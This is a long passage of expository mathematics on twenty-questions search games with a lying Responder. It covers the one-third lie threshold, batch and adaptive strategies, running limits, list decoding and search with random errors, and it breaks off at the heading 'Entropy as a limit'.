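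The three lowest lie counts, in increasing order, are a, b and c. The Questioner wins if b is above fn at the end, because only one candidate can be left. The proof is short if there are only three candidates.

- Each answer adds at least one lie to the total, so after t answers a + b + c is at least t.
- While c is greater than b, every answer also raises a + b by one. If the odd-numbered candidates receive the lie, the lowest count goes up, and otherwise the second-lowest does.
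- Consider the last moment at which b and c are equal, after t answers. At that moment a + 2b is the same as a + b + c, so it is at least t.
- The next answer opens a gap between b and c and may leave a + 2b unchanged. Every later answer raises it by at least one. At the end of the game, a + 2b is therefore at least n − 1.

Since a is no greater than b, 3b is at least n − 1. The second-lowest lie count, b, is therefore at least (n − 1)/3 at the end, which exceeds fn for any f below one third once n is large enough. So the Responder cannot keep the other two candidates possible by adding lies to the third.

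### Why a large set needs only about log M questions

With more candidates, only the first step of this proof fails. If a million candidates all have lie count 0, half of them still have a count of 0 after the first answer, and a + b + c stays at 0 for the first 18 answers. The Questioner can tolerate this delay if it is proportional to log M.

Cooper and Ellis (2009), in *Linearly bounded liars, adaptive covering codes, and deterministic random walks*, show how the candidates thin out by representing them as chips on a line. Each round, a chip moves one step in one direction if the answer would be a lie were its candidate correct, and one step in the other direction if not. Splitting the candidates by odd and even rank sends half of each pile each way, give or take one chip, so the piles spread out almost as if every chip moved by the toss of a coin. Cooper and Ellis proved that after t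 rounds the number of chips at any position differs from the coin-toss average by less than 12 log t, however many chips there were at the start. Their model always moves the odd-numbered chips the same way, but the estimate for each round is the same if the Responder reverses the directions.

For a million candidates, coin tosses would leave about 1,100 with lies in at most a quarter of the answers after 40 questions, and about four after 80. An error of 12 log t is too large to settle what happens to the last two or three candidates. (Cooper and Ellis were studying a reversed game, in which the Questioner tries to keep at least one candidate alive.)

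A more exact argument adapts the method that Gupta and Zhang use for groups of four candidates. Each group of three candidates has weight (1 − ε)^L, where ε is a small number and L is the sum of their lie counts. At the start, every group has weight 1, and there are fewer than M³ groups.

A group avoids receiving any lie only if its three ranks are all odd or all even. Each such group, with ranks i, j and k, can be paired with the group ranked i, j − 1 and k − 1. This partner receives two lies, and it weighs at least as much because its members rank at least as low. The pair's combined weight therefore shrinks to at most 1 − ε + ε²/2 times its previous value, roughly what one lie for each group would achieve. Every other group receives at least one lie, so its weight shrinks to at most 1 − ε times its previous value.

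After t answers, the total weight is at most M³(1 − ε + ε²/2)^t. The three lowest candidates cannot weigh more than the total, and taking logarithms gives

a + b + c ≥ (1 − 2ε)t − (3 ln M)/ε.

The last term is the cost of the crowd, and it is proportional to log M. The rest of the three-candidate proof goes through unchanged, so at the end of the game

3b ≥ (1 − 2ε)n − (3 ln M)/ε − 1.

The Questioner wins when the right-hand side is greater than 3fn. If f is below one third, we can choose a positive ε small enough that 1 − 2ε is greater than 3f, and the Questioner then wins once n is a large enough multiple of log M. If f is exactly one third, 3f equals 1, so no positive ε meets this condition.

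Spencer and Winkler's own result is sharper when f is close to one third. With (log₂ M)/ε questions, the second-lowest lie count is at most a constant multiple of εn below n/3.

### Two true answers to undo a lie

Haeupler and colleagues describe a simple feedback code that shows more directly where the factor of three comes from. They trace the idea to earlier work by Klim Efremenko, Ran Gelles and Haeupler. A feedback code is also a questioning strategy, so this one gives the Questioner another way to win.

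1. The sender writes the message in binary, using log₂ M bits, and inserts a 1 between neighbouring bits. The result has about 2 log₂ M bits and never contains two zeros in a row.
2. Two zeros in a row are now free to serve as a delete signal. Whenever the received record ends in 00, both sides delete its last three bits.
3. While the record is correct, the sender transmits the next bit. If the record contains an error, the sender transmits zeros until the error is gone.

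Suppose the sender transmits a 0 but the channel delivers a 1. The sender then transmits two zeros, so the record ends in 100, and both sides delete those three bits. Correcting the lie therefore uses two true answers in addition to the false one.

Haeupler and colleagues checked every case, including lies told while the sender is trying to delete an earlier one. They measure progress by the length of the correct part of the record, minus a penalty for the incorrect part. A true answer always raises this measure by at least 1, and a lie lowers it by at most 2. After n answers with at most fn lies, progress is at least

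(1 − f)n − 2fn = (1 − 3f)n.

The message is safe once progress reaches 2 log₂ M, so n = 2 log₂ M/(1 − 3f) questions are enough. By the translation bound, a game with e lies takes at least 3e + log₂ M questions, which is about log₂ M/(1 − 3f) when e = fn. The minimum number of questions is therefore between one and two times log₂ M/(1 − 3f), apart from rounding.

### The cost curve for one million candidates

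For a million candidates, the minimum is 3e + 26 questions for nine or more lies. If the Responder has exactly fn lies, then n = 3fn + 26, and solving for n gives

n = 26/(1 − 3f).

| Lie fraction f | Lies | Minimum, 26/(1 − 3f) | Code with deletions, 40/(1 − 3f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 13 | 65 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 26 | 104 | 160 |
| 0.30 | 78 | 260 | 400 |
| 0.32 | 208 | 650 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | n/3 | no finite number | no finite number |

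The formula applies from a lie fraction f of about 0.17 upwards, where the number of lies reaches nine. Each lie uses up three answers, and the Questioner needs 26 more to find the item. At f = 0.30, handling the lies takes 234 of the 260 answers. Halving the distance between f and one third doubles the length of the game. Raising f from 0.20 to 0.25 adds 39 questions, while raising it from 0.30 to 0.32 adds 390.

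The number 26 applies only to a million candidates. Other set sizes have different constants, but by Berlekamp's result the curve becomes vertical at one third for any fixed set of three or more candidates.

The Questioner can sometimes win a slightly shorter game because the number of allowed lies is rounded down. At f = 0.20, a game of 59 questions allows 11 lies (11.8 rounded down), and the Questioner needs 3 × 11 + 26 = 59 questions to handle them. Adding one question turns this win into a loss, because 60 questions allow 12 lies, and 12 lies take 62 questions.

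If exactly one third of the answers may be lies, the Questioner never has enough questions, however long the game is. A game of 300 questions allows 100 lies, but finding the answer despite 100 lies takes 326 questions. A game of 3,000 questions allows 1,000 lies, and the Questioner would then need 3,026.

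## How timing rules move the limit to one quarter or one half

The limit is one third when the Questioner hears each answer before asking the next question and the Responder may place the lies anywhere in the game. Changing either rule moves the limit. In 1992, Spencer and Winkler proved the *three-thresholds theorem*, which covers three sets of rules. Dhagat and colleagues add that the Hungarian mathematician Lajos Pósa had found some of the same results but never published them.

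| Rules | Threshold | Exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Batch game, limit on the whole game | 1/4 | The Questioner can win, but needs a number of questions proportional to M |
| Adaptive game, limit on the whole game | 1/3 | The Responder wins with five or more candidates |
| Adaptive game, limit after every answer | 1/2 | The Responder wins with three or more candidates |

The batch rule helps the Responder, who knows every later question while answering the first. A *running limit*, which applies after every answer, helps the Questioner. The Responder can still tell the truth for a while and then lie more often, but can't lie too often early on and make up for it with truthful answers later.

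### Two similar strings in every batch

In the batch game, each candidate has a fixed string of n true answers. Suppose that s of the M candidates have a 1 in some position and the other M − s have a 0. That question separates s(M − s) pairs of candidates, which is at most M²/4. All n questions together therefore separate pairs at most nM²/4 times. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so on average the two strings in a pair differ in at most

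(n/2) · M/(M − 1)

places, and at least one pair is no further apart than the average. This is a form of the Plotkin bound, which the coding theorist Morris Plotkin published in 1960. For a million candidates, the factor M/(M − 1) is 1.000001, so some two candidates have strings that differ in practically no more than half of the places.

The Responder picks those two candidates before answering any questions. On the questions where the candidates differ, it gives half of its answers in favour of each, as in the earlier argument about error-correcting codes. Whichever candidate is correct, about n/4 answers are lies, so the Questioner can't rule out either.

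The Questioner can tolerate more lies when there are few candidates. With four candidates, the Questioner can use the strings 000, 011, 101 and 110, repeated as often as necessary. Any two of them differ in two thirds of the places, so the limit is one third, the same as in the adaptive game. The limit falls to 0.30 for six candidates and to about 0.27 for 16. With f = 0.26, the Responder wins once there are more than 26 candidates and the game is long enough for rounding not to matter.

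Adaptive questioning does better because the answers show which candidates the Responder is keeping plausible. Once two candidates would each require far fewer lies than the rest, every later question can be chosen to distinguish between them. A batch of questions fixed in advance has to distinguish every pair of candidates, though most pairs turn out not to matter.

The Responder has an advantage in a batch because the questions are fixed. In the equivalent problem for codes, an adversary may be able to read the whole message before flipping any bits, or may have to decide whether to flip each bit as it passes. *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback* notes that this makes no difference when the players use no randomness. An adversary who knows the strategy can work out a fixed list of questions without seeing it.

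### Below one quarter and exactly at it

For f below one quarter, the Questioner can choose the strings one at a time. Each new string must differ from all the earlier ones in more than 2fn places. An earlier string rules out at most 2^(H(2f)·n) choices, where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). This is the binary entropy function, which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2. There are 2^n strings in total, so the Questioner can find M suitable ones if

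n ≥ log₂ M/(1 − H(2f)).

If f is below one quarter, 2f is below one half and H(2f) is below 1, so a number of questions proportional to log M is enough. For a million candidates and f = 0.20, this guarantees a batch of 687 questions, while the adaptive game takes 65. (A cleverer choice of strings might need fewer than 687.)

Pelc had already proved, in a paper on coding theory, that one quarter is the limit for the batch game. He writes in his survey that Spencer and Winkler later rediscovered the result. A typographical error in the coding theory paper changed his condition for an impossible search from f greater than one quarter to f greater than or equal to one quarter. Spencer and Winkler showed that the Questioner can still win at exactly one quarter, but only with a number of questions proportional to M.

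With 2^20 candidates, for example, the Questioner writes each number as 20 binary digits and asks questions such as "Do the first, fourth and ninth digits contain an odd number of 1s?" There are 2^19 questions, one for every set of digits that includes the first. The true answers for any two numbers differ on at least half of them. The Responder may lie in a quarter of the answers, which is just enough to leave two candidates possible. The Questioner wins by leaving out any one question. The Responder may then lie at most 131,071 times, a quarter of the remaining 524,287 questions rounded down. The true answers for any two numbers still differ on at least 262,143 questions, which is 2 × 131,071 + 1.

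A sharper form of the Plotkin bound shows that little improvement is possible. At f = 1/4, n questions can distinguish at most 2n + 2 candidates, so a million candidates need at least 499,999 questions. The earlier Fano plane example, with 16 candidates and seven questions, meets this bound exactly.

### The running limit

With a running limit of one half, the Responder wins if there are at least three candidates. The first answer must be true, because one lie in one answer would exceed the limit. The Responder gives the answer that keeps the larger group of candidates, which leaves at least two, say A and B, with no lies counted against them. Each later answer that separates A and B counts as a lie against one of them, and the Responder alternates between them. Neither ever has lies in more than half of the answers so far, so the Questioner can't rule out either.

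If the running limit f is below one half, the first two answers must both be true, because 2f is less than 1. In the nine-question game in the previous section, the Responder began by answering "no" to "Is it B?" and "Is it C?" Under a running limit of one third, those two answers would have proved that the item was A. The Responder won that game by using early lies that only the later answers would bring within the limit.

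A larger set takes more work, but the Questioner can settle any single question by asking it often enough. Suppose that i answers have gone by and the Questioner now asks one question k more times. The Responder may have told at most f(i + k) lies by the end. Even if all of them fall on this question, the majority is right as long as f(i + k) is less than k/2, which means

k > 2fi/(1 − 2f).

For any f below one half, the Questioner can settle each binary digit of the item in turn by repeating the question enough times. This proves that the threshold is one half.

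This method takes many questions because the Responder can save up lies. If f = 0.4 and the first 1,000 answers were all true, the Responder can lie 666 times in a row without breaking the rule. The Questioner has to repeat the next question until the true answers are sure to outnumber the lies. Each repeat also allows the Responder more lies, so settling the next digit takes just over 4,000 repeats. The game is then about 5,000 answers long, and the digit after that takes another 20,000.

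In general, each digit multiplies the length of the game by about 1/(1 − 2f). M candidates require log₂ M digits, so the game takes roughly M^x questions, where x = log₂(1/(1 − 2f)). For a million candidates, that is several hundred thousand questions at f = 0.25 and several trillion at f = 0.4.

The Questioner can work out all these repeats in advance, so the method also works in a batch. Pelc proved that under a running limit, the number of questions a batch needs grows in proportion to log M if f is below one quarter, but as a power of M if f is from one quarter up to one half. Search is therefore possible up to one half with or without adaptive questions, but above one quarter only an adaptive Questioner can search quickly.

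### Weighting the candidates

Settling one digit at a time wastes most of the answers, because the Questioner makes sure of each digit before asking about the next. It is better to keep all the candidates, give each one a weight, and lower that weight whenever an answer would be a lie if the candidate were correct. *Noisy searching* (2021) describes such weights as a typical technique for searching with errors.

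*A Framework for Searching in Graphs in the Presence of Errors* (Dereniowski, Tiegel and colleagues, 2018) divides a candidate's weight by (1 − f)/f for each lie, which is 1.5 when f = 0.4. If a question splits the total weight evenly, either answer shrinks half of the weight by a third, so the total falls to 5/6 of what it was. After t such questions, the total is M(5/6)^t. A candidate that is still possible has at most 0.4t lies, so its weight is at least 1.5^(−0.4t), or about 0.850^t. The total falls faster than this minimum, since 5/6 is about 0.833. With a million candidates, 687 even splits would bring the total below the minimum weight of a single possible candidate.

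For other values of f, the same calculation gives log₂ M/(1 − H(f)) questions. Dereniowski and colleagues prove that this number is enough for a search in a network, where the Questioner names a point and gets a direction to follow from there. Such a reply can carry more information than a "yes" or "no". A yes-or-no question cannot always split the weight evenly. If three candidates have equal weight, for example, the closest split is two against one.

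In 1991, Aslam and Dhagat, in *Searching in the Presence of Linearly Bounded Errors*, got around this problem with a strategy in three stages.

1. For each lie count, the Questioner puts half of the candidates with that count on each side of the question. This also splits the total weight almost evenly. After t questions, at most ft + 1 more candidates survive than exact halving would predict. For a million candidates and f = 0.4, at most 276 remain after 687 questions.
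2. The Questioner spreads these out by ignoring some of the lies against them and then splits them by odd and even rank, as in the previous section. Among the 20 lowest, at least nine receive a lie each time, so their average lie count rises by at least 0.45 per question. The limit rises by only 0.4, so it eventually falls behind, and the Questioner can continue until no more than 20 candidates are left.
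3. The Questioner finds the right one by settling questions through repetition. Twenty candidates take five such questions, however large the original set was.

The first two stages take a number of questions proportional to log M. Each question in the third stage multiplies the length of the game by at most a constant, and the number of these questions depends only on f, so the total is still proportional to log M. Spencer and Winkler reached the same result independently. The constant of proportionality becomes very large as f approaches one half, because the limit rises almost as fast as the average lie count in the second stage, and more candidates are left for the third.

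The third stage fails when the limit applies only to the whole game, because the Responder could then use all fn lies on the last few candidates. Settling a single question by majority would take more than 2fn answers, and the Questioner has only n.

### A few looks at the answers

Meghal Gupta, Venkatesan Guruswami and Rachel Yun Zhang showed in *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback* that the Questioner can bring the limit back to one third by looking at the answers a few times during the game. For any lie fraction below one third, the Questioner needs only a fixed number of batches, however large the set is, and the number of questions is still proportional to log M. This largely answers a question in Pelc's survey about how many batches the Questioner needs to do essentially as well as with adaptive questions.

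They state the result for feedback codes, where a message has k = log₂ M bits. The feedback totals only a constant multiple of log k bits, which is enough to specify the positions of a few bits in the message. In a million-bit message, specifying one position takes 20 bits. In Haeupler and colleagues' earlier work, getting close to one third without random choices required more than two thirds as many bits of feedback as the sender transmitted.

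In the new construction, a, b and c are again the three lowest lie counts. The Questioner wants a + b + c to rise by about one per answer until only two candidates are left, and a + b to rise at that rate afterward. The Questioner also tracks z, the lie count of the candidate at a large fixed rank. Before each group of batches, the Questioner chooses one of three methods.

1. If c is close to z, the Questioner uses an ordinary code in which any two strings differ in about half of the places. Nearly all candidates then collect lies in almost half of the answers, but the Responder can keep three of them down to a quarter each. In that case a + b + c rises by only three quarters per answer. However, a + b + z still rises by about one, so a gap opens between c and z.
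2. If the gap is wide, no candidate from behind can catch up with the lowest three for a while, so the Questioner concentrates on separating the leaders. The Questioner names a few digits that distinguish them, which divides the whole set into groups with one leader in each. The group with the lowest lie count gets one string, the even-ranked groups get a second and the remaining groups get a third. Any two of these strings differ in two thirds of the places. Over several batches, the two lowest groups together gain about two thirds of a lie per answer, and the third-lowest gains at least one third.
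3. If only two candidates remain, the Questioner names a digit in which they differ and asks about it for the rest of the game.

Spencer and Winkler's odd and even ranks would also make a + b + c rise fast enough in the second method. But a + b + z might then rise by only half a lie per answer, and the Questioner would never recover what was lost in the first method. So the members of the lowest group get slightly different strings instead of the same one. All but a few candidates then gain at least a third of a lie per answer, so a + b + z also rises fast enough. The rest of the argument is the same as in the adaptive game.

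Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang also proved that less feedback would not be enough. If there are too few possible feedback messages, some large group of candidates remains in which the Responder can use the same feedback to confuse any two members. For that group, the Questioner does no better than by asking all the questions in a single batch, so the Plotkin bound applies and the limit falls back to one quarter.

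The number of batches must also grow as f approaches one third. In the game with a fixed number of lies, by contrast, Dumitriu and Spencer (2005), in *The Two-Batch Liar Game over an Arbitrary Channel*, call the effect of allowing only two batches "asymptotically negligible". When the limit is a fraction of the answers, the Responder can exploit the timing of the Questioner's look at the answers. Suppose the Questioner looks only once, after a share b of the answers.

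- If b is less than one tenth, the Responder answers "no" to everything in the first batch. The look then tells the Questioner nothing, and the Responder treats the second batch as an ordinary batch game, with lies in about a quarter of the answers. The lies make up at most b + (1 − b)/4 of the whole game, which is less than 0.325.
- If b is one tenth or more, the Responder uses the fact that any large set contains three candidates whose first-batch strings all differ from some common string in only about a quarter of the places. The Responder gives that string as the answers and then plays the three-candidate game, with lies in a third of the remaining answers. The total is about b/4 + (1 − b)/3, which is at most 0.325.

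Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang's proof uses rounder numbers, which give a slightly weaker cap of about 0.331. For large sets, the true limit with a single look is at least one quarter, because the Questioner can reach that by ignoring the look, and at most 0.325.

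## Settling for a short list of candidates

Once a third of the answers may be lies, the Responder can always keep two candidates possible in a large set. The Questioner can still learn a good deal if allowed to name up to ℓ candidates, one of which must be the item. Coding theorists call this *list decoding*, and Peter Elias and John Wozencraft introduced it in the 1950s. To win, the Responder must then keep ℓ + 1 candidates possible, which takes more lies.

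*List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback* gives a limit for every list length in the adaptive game. If the set is large enough, no strategy yields a list of ℓ candidates at the lie fraction

1/2 − 1/(2^(ℓ+2) − 2).

This is 1/3 for a single candidate, 3/7 for a list of two and 7/15 for a list of three.

### How the Responder keeps three candidates

For a list of two, the Responder picks seven candidates and ignores the rest. Suppose there are 700 questions and 300 lies, so f is 3/7. Every question puts at most three of the seven on the smaller side. If the Responder always contradicts that side, each answer adds at most three lies to the total across the seven candidates, and the average per candidate after 700 questions is at most 300. As in the game with three candidates, the Questioner can spread the lies unevenly, so a low average is not enough. The Responder therefore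 plays in steps.

1. Contradict the smaller side until the lowest candidate could receive a lie at every remaining question and still finish at 300. That candidate is now safe, and the Responder sets it aside.
2. Of the other six, give up the three with the highest lie counts.
3. Play the three-candidate game with the last three, which saves two of them.

The first step must end at some point, since otherwise all seven candidates would finish above 300 and so would their average. Suppose it ends after T answers. The lowest lie count is then 300 − (700 − T), or T − 400. All seven add up to at most 3T, so the other six add up to at most 2T + 400, and the lowest three of those to at most T + 200. In the three-candidate game, the Responder can hold the second-lowest count to a third of the present total plus the questions left, which is

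(T + 200 + 700 − T)/3 = 300.

As in the three-candidate game, T cancels out.

For a list of three, the Responder starts with 15 candidates, sets one aside, gives up seven of the other 14 and plays the seven-candidate game with the remaining seven. Each further place on the list adds another such round, which roughly doubles the number of candidates the Responder needs and roughly halves the distance between the limit and one half.

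### A list of two is possible up to 3/7

Gupta and Zhang also proved that the Questioner can narrow the list to two candidates at any lie fraction below 3/7. The Questioner splits the candidates by odd and even rank, as in Spencer and Winkler's strategy for finding a single candidate. The proof has to track the four lowest lie counts, a, b, c and d, and it rests on two facts.

- The gap between c and d never exceeds the gap between a and b by more than 1.
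- The sum a/2 + b + c + d rises by about 3/2 or more per answer. A lie against ranks 1 and 3 adds 3/2, and a lie against ranks 2 and 4 adds 2. Ties with candidates further back can delay the rise, but only by an amount that is small in a long enough game.

Leaving out small terms, the sum is at least 3n/2 at the end of the game. Since d is the largest of the four, d must have reached 3n/7 by then. Take the moment when it does, with r questions left, and write a as 3n/7 − p. The first fact gives

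b + c ≥ 6n/7 − p,

and the second gives

b + c ≥ 6n/7 − 3r/2 + p/2.

Adding a third of the first line to two thirds of the second eliminates p and gives b + c ≥ 6n/7 − r. Each question puts ranks 2 and 3 on opposite sides, so b + c rises by at least one with each of the r remaining questions. At the end, b + c is at least 6n/7, so c is at least 3n/7 and at most two candidates are left.

The number of questions is proportional to log M, but the constant in the proof is very large. At a lie fraction of 3/7 − 2ε, the proof uses 24 · log₂ M/ε³ questions, which is 480 million for a million candidates and ε = 0.01. The volume bound, adjusted for a list of two, rules out only games shorter than about 600 questions.

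### Three candidates or more

Gupta and Zhang found that splitting by odd and even rank does not reach 7/15 for a list of three. Against this strategy, a Responder can keep four candidates possible with lies in only 31/67 of the answers, by contradicting the even ranks for a long stretch, then the odd ranks for a shorter one, and so on. The table shows the four lowest lie counts in a game of 6,700 questions with a very large set. These counts are upper limits, apart from a small allowance for rounding.

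| Ranks contradicted | Questions so far | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 3,200 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Odd | 4,800 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Even | 5,600 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,800 |
| Odd | 6,000 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Even | 6,400 | 2,000 | 2,800 | 2,800 | 3,100 |
| Odd | 6,700 | 2,300 | 2,800 | 3,100 | 3,100 |

Four candidates finish with about 3,100 lies or fewer, whereas 7/15 of 6,700 is about 3,127. This small gap (0.463 against 0.467) leaves the three-candidate limit unknown. Some other strategy might reach 7/15, or a cleverer Responder might beat every strategy with a smaller fraction of lies.

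If a longer list is acceptable, the Questioner can tolerate more lies. *Comparison-based search in the presence of errors* (Borgstrom and Kosaraju, 1993) showed that for any lie fraction f below one half, the Questioner can confine the item to a set whose size depends on f but not on M. Pelc reports that this takes a number of questions proportional to log M, all of which can be comparisons of the form "Is the number less than y?" Gupta and Zhang's bound shows that the set has to grow as f approaches one half. It must have room for at least three candidates at f = 0.45, five at 0.49 and eight at 0.499.

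Borgstrom and Kosaraju also showed how to identify the item itself with comparisons when the limit applies after every answer. Their method again works for any f below one half and takes a number of questions proportional to log M. Once the Questioner has narrowed the candidates to a set of constant size, repeating questions finishes the search, as in Aslam and Dhagat's third stage.

### Lists in the batch game

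A batch Questioner gains less from a short list. The limit is 1/4 for one or two candidates and 5/16 for three.

A majority vote explains these numbers. In a good batch, the true answers for any small set of candidates look like independent coin tosses. To keep several candidates possible, the Responder gives whichever answer is true for most of them, which makes it a lie for the rest.

- Two candidates disagree on half of the questions. That makes half a lie per question, or 1/4 for each candidate.
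- Three candidates all agree on a quarter of the questions, and on the rest one of them is in the minority. That makes 3/4 of a lie per question, which is again 1/4 for each.
- Four candidates have an average minority of 1.25, or 5/16 for each.

The Responder can therefore keep a third candidate possible without telling more lies. In *Zero-Rate Thresholds and New Capacity Bounds for List-Decoding and List-Recovery* (2022), Resch, Yuan and Zhang interpret a formula that the coding theorist Blinovsky found in 1986 in this way. They also extended the result to questions with more than two possible answers, after finding a flaw in an earlier proof for that case.

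For a list of ℓ candidates, the batch limit is

1/2 − C(2s,s)/2^(2s+1), where s is ℓ/2 rounded up.

Gupta and Zhang print the formula with ℓ/2 rounded down. That must be a slip, because it would make the limit for a single candidate 0 instead of 1/4. Resch and colleagues write the formula in terms of the list length plus one, which agrees with rounding up. *Upper bound on list-decoding radius of binary codes* (Polyanskiy, 2014) has a separate formula for lists of odd length, which also gives 1/4 for one candidate and 5/16 for three.

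| Longest list allowed | Batch limit | Adaptive limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/7 |
| 3 | 5/16 | between 3/7 and 7/15 |

(The lower figure in the last row holds because a list of two also satisfies the rule for a list of three.)

The batch limit approaches one half slowly as the list gets longer. Its distance from one half shrinks in proportion to 1/√ℓ, and the limit doesn't pass 3/7 until the list has 31 candidates. Gupta and Zhang conjecture that the adaptive limit approaches one half exponentially fast, which their bound would allow. No one has yet proved that it approaches one half any faster than the batch limit does.

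### Fewer questions, and the work of finding the list

A list can also shorten the game. Joshi, McMorrow and colleagues review what coding theorists know about very large sets in *Efficient and rate-optimal list-decoding in the presence of minimal feedback*. An adaptive Questioner who must name the item itself needs about log₂ M/(1 − H(f)) questions as long as f is below (3 − √5)/4, or about 0.191. Above that point the number of questions rises more steeply, and it becomes infinite at one third. If a list of constant length is enough, the same formula holds approximately for f up to one half. The table shows how many questions each doubling of the set adds.

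| Lie fraction f | To name the item | To name a list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.30 | 14.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.32 | 36.0 | 10.5 |
| 0.40 | impossible | 34.4 |

At low lie fractions, settling for a short list saves almost no questions. It saves the most at lie fractions just below one third, where the adaptive Questioner spends most of the game separating the last few candidates.

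A batch can also come close to the right-hand column if the list is allowed to be long enough. The difficulty is computing which candidates belong on the list. Comparing the answers with every candidate's string is infeasible when a message has a thousand bits, because there are 2^1000 candidates. For binary codes without feedback, no one knows an efficient method that works near the best possible message length. Joshi and colleagues found such a method for codes with feedback. In the simpler version, the sender sees every bit that arrives.

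1. The sender transmits the message as it is, with no protection.
2. The sender sees which bits arrived wrong and transmits a compressed description of their positions. If a fraction p of k bits was wrong, this takes about k · H(p) bits.
3. Some bits of the description also arrive wrong, so the sender describes those errors in turn, and so on. The descriptions eventually become short.
4. The sender protects the last description with an ordinary list-decodable code. The receiver decodes it and works backwards to the message.

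With random errors at a rate f, the total length is k(1 + H(f) + H(f)² + ...), which equals k/(1 − H(f)). An adversary can instead save its flips for particular stages, but Joshi and colleagues prove that the transmission still stays within their bound. However, the receiver does not know how many bits were wrong at each stage, so it cannot tell where one stage ends and the next begins. It tries every combination of rounded error rates, and each combination can add candidates to the list.

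Their main version needs very little feedback. From time to time the receiver sends back a small random sample of the bits that arrived, and the sender uses it to estimate the error rate. Because the sender cannot describe errors it has not seen, it computes check values from the previous stage and sends enough of them for the receiver to correct that stage. As messages get longer, the feedback becomes a negligible share of the transmission, though the scheme now has a small chance of failing.

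The list is "short" only in the sense that its length does not depend on the length of the message. If the scheme transmits at a rate within ε of the best possible, the bound on the list's length is exponential in ε^(−3/2) · log²(1/ε), times an unspecified constant. At ε = 0.01, the exponent is about 21,000 before multiplying by that constant. According to Resch and colleagues, random codes can work with lists of length proportional to 1/ε, but without an efficient way to decode them.

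### What a short list is worth

A list is useful if the Questioner has some other source of information. *Advances in List Decoding of Polynomial Codes* (2026) gives this as a reason to use list decoding in communication, because a receiver who knows something else about the message can strike candidates off the list. One reliable yes-or-no answer from outside the game is enough to decide between two candidates, and two are enough for three or four. Finding one item in a million with reliable answers alone would take 20, so a Questioner who uses unreliable answers to narrow the search to two candidates needs 19 fewer reliable ones. In Rényi's example of the faulty machine, an engineer who has narrowed the search to two components can take one of them out and inspect it.

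Asking the same Responder more questions cannot replace the outside check, because a longer game also allows more lies, and the Responder can plan from the start to finish with two candidates left. The Questioner cannot safely pick the candidate with fewer lies against it either. Suppose f = 0.4 and 1,000 questions have been asked. If the item is the first candidate, the Responder has lied 100 times, and if it is the second, 390 times. Both counts are within the limit of 400, and a Responder who chooses where to lie may have wanted the Questioner to trust the lower one. Without a reliable check, the Questioner knows that the item is one of the two but has no sound way to choose between them.

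## Random errors and the gap between them and chosen lies

The Questioner can learn much more from a difference between two lie counts when errors are random than when lies are chosen. Suppose each answer is false with probability p = 0.4, and after 1,000 questions one candidate has a lie count of 370 and another has 390. If both were equally likely at the start, the first is now about 3,300 times as likely as the second, because each of the second candidate's 20 extra errors divides its odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the lies were chosen, with a limit of 40 per cent, the same difference would not favour either candidate, because both counts are within the limit.

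Evidence of this kind builds up at any error rate below one half, so a search with random errors can still succeed, though it takes longer and may end in a wrong result.

### Repeating each question

The simplest method is to repeat a question until one answer is far enough ahead of the other. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, work out the cost. Each "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of "yes" by (1 − p)/p, and each "no" divides them by the same factor, so only the lead matters. To hold the chance of a wrong conclusion to δ, the Questioner stops when the lead reaches

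log((1 − δ)/δ) / log((1 − p)/p), rounded up.

The correct answer's lead over the wrong one grows by an average of 1 − 2p with each repeat, so the expected number of repeats is at most the required lead divided by 1 − 2p.

Numbering a million candidates takes 20 binary digits. For a total risk of 1 per cent, the Questioner can accept a risk of 0.05 per cent on each digit. At p = 0.1, one answer has to lead the other by four, which takes about five repeats per digit, so the whole search takes about 100 questions. At p = 0.4, the lead has to be 19, and the search takes about 1,900 questions.

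A larger set has more digits to get wrong, so each digit needs more repeats and the total number of questions grows faster than log M. Pelc describes a version that repeats each question a number of times proportional to log M and takes the majority answer, for a total proportional to (log M)². For a fixed level of confidence, the Questioner only needs to repeat each question a number of times proportional to log log M.

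### Keeping a probability for each candidate

The Questioner does better by weighting the candidates, as under a running limit, instead of settling the digits. With random errors, each candidate starts with weight 1/M, and each answer multiplies that candidate's weight by 1 − p if the answer would be true for it and by p if it would be false. A candidate's share of the total weight is the probability that it is the item, given the answers so far. The next question should split the total weight in half.

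With four candidates and p = 0.1, each candidate starts with a probability of 25 per cent. If the answer to "Is it A or B?" is "yes", A and B rise to 45 per cent each and C and D fall to 5. A "yes" to "Is it A or C?" then puts A at 81 per cent, B and C at 9 each and D at 1. A "no" to "Is it A?" makes A, B and C equally likely, at about 32 per cent each, and leaves D at about 4. In the game with one lie, the same three answers ruled out D and left the other three possible.

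An even split halves the total weight whatever the answer is, because half of it shrinks by a factor of 1 − p and the other half by a factor of p. The item's share of the total is therefore multiplied by 2(1 − p) after a true answer and by 2p after a false one. At p = 0.1 these factors are 1.8 and 0.2. Measured in doublings, a true answer adds 1 + log₂(1 − p), which is about 0.85, and a false one adds 1 + log₂ p, which is about −2.32. True answers are nine times as common, so the average gain is 0.53 doublings per question. For any p, the average is

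(1 − p)(1 + log₂(1 − p)) + p(1 + log₂ p) = 1 − H(p),

where H is the same binary entropy function as in the batch game. The item starts with a share of 1/M and needs about log₂ M doublings before it dominates. The leading cost of the search is therefore

log₂ M/(1 − H(p)),

which is about 38 questions for a million candidates at p = 0.1.

Late in the search, one candidate may hold most of the probability, and then no question splits the total evenly. For searches in networks, *Noisy searching* leaves the heaviest candidate out of the count. The others together weigh at most 1/2^t after t questions, even if the heaviest candidate changes during the search. When only comparisons are allowed, the Questioner asks the same comparison several times in a row, sets aside the number used in it, and moves on. A short second search among the numbers set aside finds the item.

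### Entropy as a limit

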